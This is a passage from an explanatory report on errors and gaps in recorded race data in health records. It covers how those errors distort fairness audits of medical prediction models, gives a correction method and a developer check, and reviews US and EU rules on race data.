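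Errors were larger in smaller populations. In Arkansas, the early data showed almost no difference in hypertension rates between Hispanic patients and Asian and Pacific Islander patients, but the later data showed a gap of more than five percentage points. In individual practices, 13.4% of the early rates were wrong by more than ten percentage points. Auditing a single clinic is therefore much riskier than auditing nationally, and a provider could time an audit to get a flattering result.

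Filling in missing races from names and addresses significantly reduced the average error in the gaps between racial groups for only three of the six outcomes, and it often overestimated the rates for minority groups.

The study has two main limits. Its dates show when an entry reached the national registry, so a practice may have known a patient's race before then. It also leaves out roughly 900,000 patients whose race was missing or unusable. Many of them may be healthy people who visited only once, which could explain why late entries are associated with illness in this study, while missing entries are associated with minor complaints in English emergency departments.

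The causes of the delays are unclear. Patients whose race was recorded on time were more likely to attend practices with software that automates billing and administration. The software may speed up recording, but these practices may also be better organized in other ways. Gosciak and colleagues doubt that patients' reluctance to answer matters much. They found that the share of White patients was similar among those whose entry changed from "declined" or "unknown" to a known race and among other patients. This is weak evidence, since reluctance could be equally common in every racial group.

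### Correcting an audit for wrong labels

Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024), in *De-Biasing the Bias*, offer a way to calculate how far wrong race labels could have distorted an audit. Their method starts with probabilities instead of a single label, so a patient with a 77% chance of being Black counts as 0.77 of a Black patient. It also works with yes-or-no labels, so an analyst could apply it to a hospital's race field.

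For the share of sick patients whom a model misses, the error in a group's estimated rate is, in a large sample:

error = [(1 − w) × m × e₁ − w × (1 − m) × e₂] / s

Here *w* is the group's estimated miss rate, *m* is the miss rate for everyone, and *s* is the group's true share of the sick patients. The average error in the group probabilities is *e₁* among patients the model missed and *e₂* among those it flagged.

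In the example above, the model missed 300 patients and flagged 700. Suppose the probabilities understate group B's share of the missed patients by two percentage points and overstate its share of the flagged patients by two. The audit then counts 74 missed and 134 flagged patients in group B, instead of 80 and 120. Group B's estimated miss rate is 74 / 208 = 35.6% instead of 40%, an error of −4.4 points, which matches the formula. The estimated gap with group A shrinks from 12.5 points to 7.0.

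If the probabilities instead overstate B's share by two points among both missed and flagged patients, the estimate is 39.1%, which is almost right. An audit is therefore most vulnerable to labels that err in opposite directions for the patients a model misses and those it flags.

An analyst can't observe *e₁* and *e₂* without knowing everyone's true race. Wastvedt and colleagues therefore suggest trying a range of plausible values and reporting the lowest and highest results. If a gap between groups remains across the whole range, wrong labels probably didn't cause it.

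They tried this on a model based on SCORE, an osteoporosis screening tool, using 100,000 test records of women on Medicare, the US insurance program mainly for older people. They assumed that the estimated size of each racial group was off by 5%, 10% or 20%. When the errors in race were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in false-positive rates between groups remained even at high levels of error. In the worst case, when the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated, the ranges for all four groups' false-positive rates overlapped at 20%, so the audit could no longer show whether the rates differed.

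Wastvedt and colleagues consider unrelated errors more realistic here, because they see no reason why women with osteoporosis would have names unusual for their racial group or live where few others share their race. This seems too optimistic, because the model predicts a recorded diagnosis, and access to diagnosis can vary by neighborhood, which also affects the guesses about race.

The method also needs outside figures for each group's share of the people with the disease, and the researchers had to drop two of their six groups because they couldn't find accurate figures for them. Nor can the method make up for a lack of patients. In most of their simulations, chance variation caused more uncertainty than wrong labels did, and this is especially likely for small groups.

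### A check for developers

A developer can check how much a model depends on the quality of its race records without knowing any patient's true race. The first step is a table that shows, for each race code and for blank entries, the number of patients and how many had the outcome. A much higher or lower outcome rate among patients with blank entries is a warning sign.

The developer should then make the same table for each hospital and each year, and look for codes that only one hospital uses and for large differences in the share of blank entries between hospitals with similar patients.

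The tables should use the race entry that was on file when the model would have made its prediction, not the one on file today. In the registry data that Gosciak and colleagues used, 41% of patients from a quarter in early 2018 had no race on file right after the quarter ended, but all of them have one now. A model trained on the completed records would have had no blank race entries in its training data, but many in the records it received in use.

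Next, the developer retrains the model several times, coding race differently each time and keeping everything else the same, including the patients and the random starting values. The table shows the results for the invented hospital from earlier, where clerks left race blank for half of group B's severely ill patients. The model has no measure of severity.

| Treatment of blanks | Predicted risk, entry "A" | Predicted risk, entry "B" | Predicted risk, blank |
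|---|---|---|---|
| Separate "unknown" category | 11.2% | 9.9% | 19.4% |
| Counted as A | 11.5% | 9.9% | 11.5% |
| Counted as B | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |
| Race left out of the model | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

If the hospital gives extra monitoring to patients with a risk of 15% or more, all 280 patients with a blank entry get it under the first coding and none do under the others. A developer should report the average shift in risk for each group when the coding changes, the largest shift for any patient, and the number of patients who cross the threshold.

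When predictions change this much, the developer should find out what the blanks stand in for, which here is severity, and add a measure of it, not only choose the most accurate coding. If the predictions barely change, the treatment of blanks and codes probably matters little for that model. But this check can't detect entries that are wrong under every coding, such as a clerk's bad guess. Testing for those requires adding artificial errors, as in the experiment proposed earlier.

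### Should developers warrant their race data?

Tsalidis and colleagues want every medical AI model trained on race data to carry a label about the data. The developer would name the source and include one of two statements. In the preferred statement, the developer describes how the hospital collected each person's race, for example through online forms that patients filled in themselves. In the other, the developer acknowledges not knowing how the data were collected and being unable to vouch for their quality.

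Tsalidis and colleagues expect many developers to need the second statement initially, particularly for models trained on old records. They hope buyers will come to prefer models with the first statement, which would give developers a reason to seek better data. They also want developers to disclose when race has been imputed, and to describe each dataset separately if a model uses several.

These statements hardly amount to a warranty, because neither promises a maximum error rate or gives a hospital any remedy if the data turn out to be bad. "Patients reported their own race" could be true of a dataset in which 40% of patients reported nothing. The label would be more useful if it included the share of patients with no recorded race at each hospital, how the developer merged the codes, and the results of retraining under different codings.

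*The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications* (Arora, Alderman and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier proposals for "datasheets" and "nutrition labels" that describe what a dataset contains. The experts surveyed for the paper generally wanted guidelines on the diversity of health data but disagreed about how to put them into practice.

### Which rules cover race data?

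| Rule | What it requires | Does it cover the accuracy of race entries? |
|---|---|---|
| US race and ethnicity standard, revised in 2024 | Common categories for federal data | No |
| US nondiscrimination rule for patient-care tools | Reasonable efforts to find tools that use race and reduce the risk of discrimination | Not explicitly |
| US disclosure rule for decision-support software, until December 28, 2026 | Information about a tool's inputs, training data and performance | No, only disclosure |
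| EU AI Act, Article 10, postponed | Data as representative, error-free and complete as possible | Yes, but only as part of a general duty |

The Office of Management and Budget sets the American standard, which applies to federal agencies and organizations that receive federal funds. Hospitals may offer patients more detailed categories as long as these fit into the standard ones. The combined race and ethnicity question adopted in 2024 may reduce errors among patients who consider "Hispanic" a complete answer. However, some people consulted about the change worried that Afro-Latino patients would feel they had to choose between "Hispanic" and "Black".

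The nondiscrimination rule implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act and covers health programs that receive federal money. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), these programs have an "ongoing duty" to look for decision-support tools with inputs that measure race, and they must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from each tool. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) explained in a letter that the rule does not prescribe specific steps. The duty to search would not cover a tool that leaves out race but predicts costs instead of illness, although the rule's general ban on discrimination would still apply.

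In October 2025, a federal court in Mississippi struck down some provisions of the rule to the extent that they covered gender identity. A June 2026 notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists those provisions. The section on decision-support tools is not among them, so it remains in force with the rest of the rule.

Enforcement of civil rights law also narrowed in July 2026, when HHS ended liability for disparate impact under its Title VI regulations. These regulations ban racial discrimination in programs HHS funds. A policy has a disparate impact if it harms one group more than another, whether or not anyone intended it. HHS can still treat statistical disparities as evidence of intentional discrimination. The announcement leaves open whether the change affects how HHS will enforce Section 1557 against a biased model.

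The disclosure rule is about to lose most of its effect on AI. Since January 2025, it has required makers of certified health-record software to provide 31 pieces of information about each predictive tool they supply, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on medical AI. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists the use of specific demographic data and descriptions of the training and test data among them. A hospital could therefore learn whether race was an input, but not necessarily how it was recorded.

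A new rule, HTI-5, removes these requirements. GAO's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* gives its main effective date as December 28, 2026, so the requirements still apply in early December. The government's reasons included the cost to developers and the fact that clinicians rarely opened the information during care. Nonalgorithmic accepts the second point but argues that the information was meant for the hospital staff who buy and monitor software. That argument is persuasive for race data, because a doctor treating a patient can do little about how a model's training data coded race, while a purchasing committee can reject the model.

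Hospitals will now have to ask for this information in their contracts. *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* (Runquist, 2026) includes a checklist to use before buying a tool, sample contract clauses, and criteria for deciding whether a model should keep race as an input. Large hospital systems probably have more power to insist on such clauses than small clinics.

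The EU's AI Act goes further than the American rules by setting a standard for the data itself. Developers must meet that standard only as far as possible, which leaves room for argument about how many blank or wrong race entries they may accept. The Act also requires developers of high-risk systems to account for where their data came from and how it was collected. But an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

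In September 2026, the NHS Race and Health Observatory called for England's health service to build racial equity into its use of AI and involve patients from diverse communities early (*Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI*, 2026). The call followed a national roundtable in July and has no legal force. Early involvement could still improve how race is recorded if hospitals asked those patients which categories they recognize and what would make them willing to answer.
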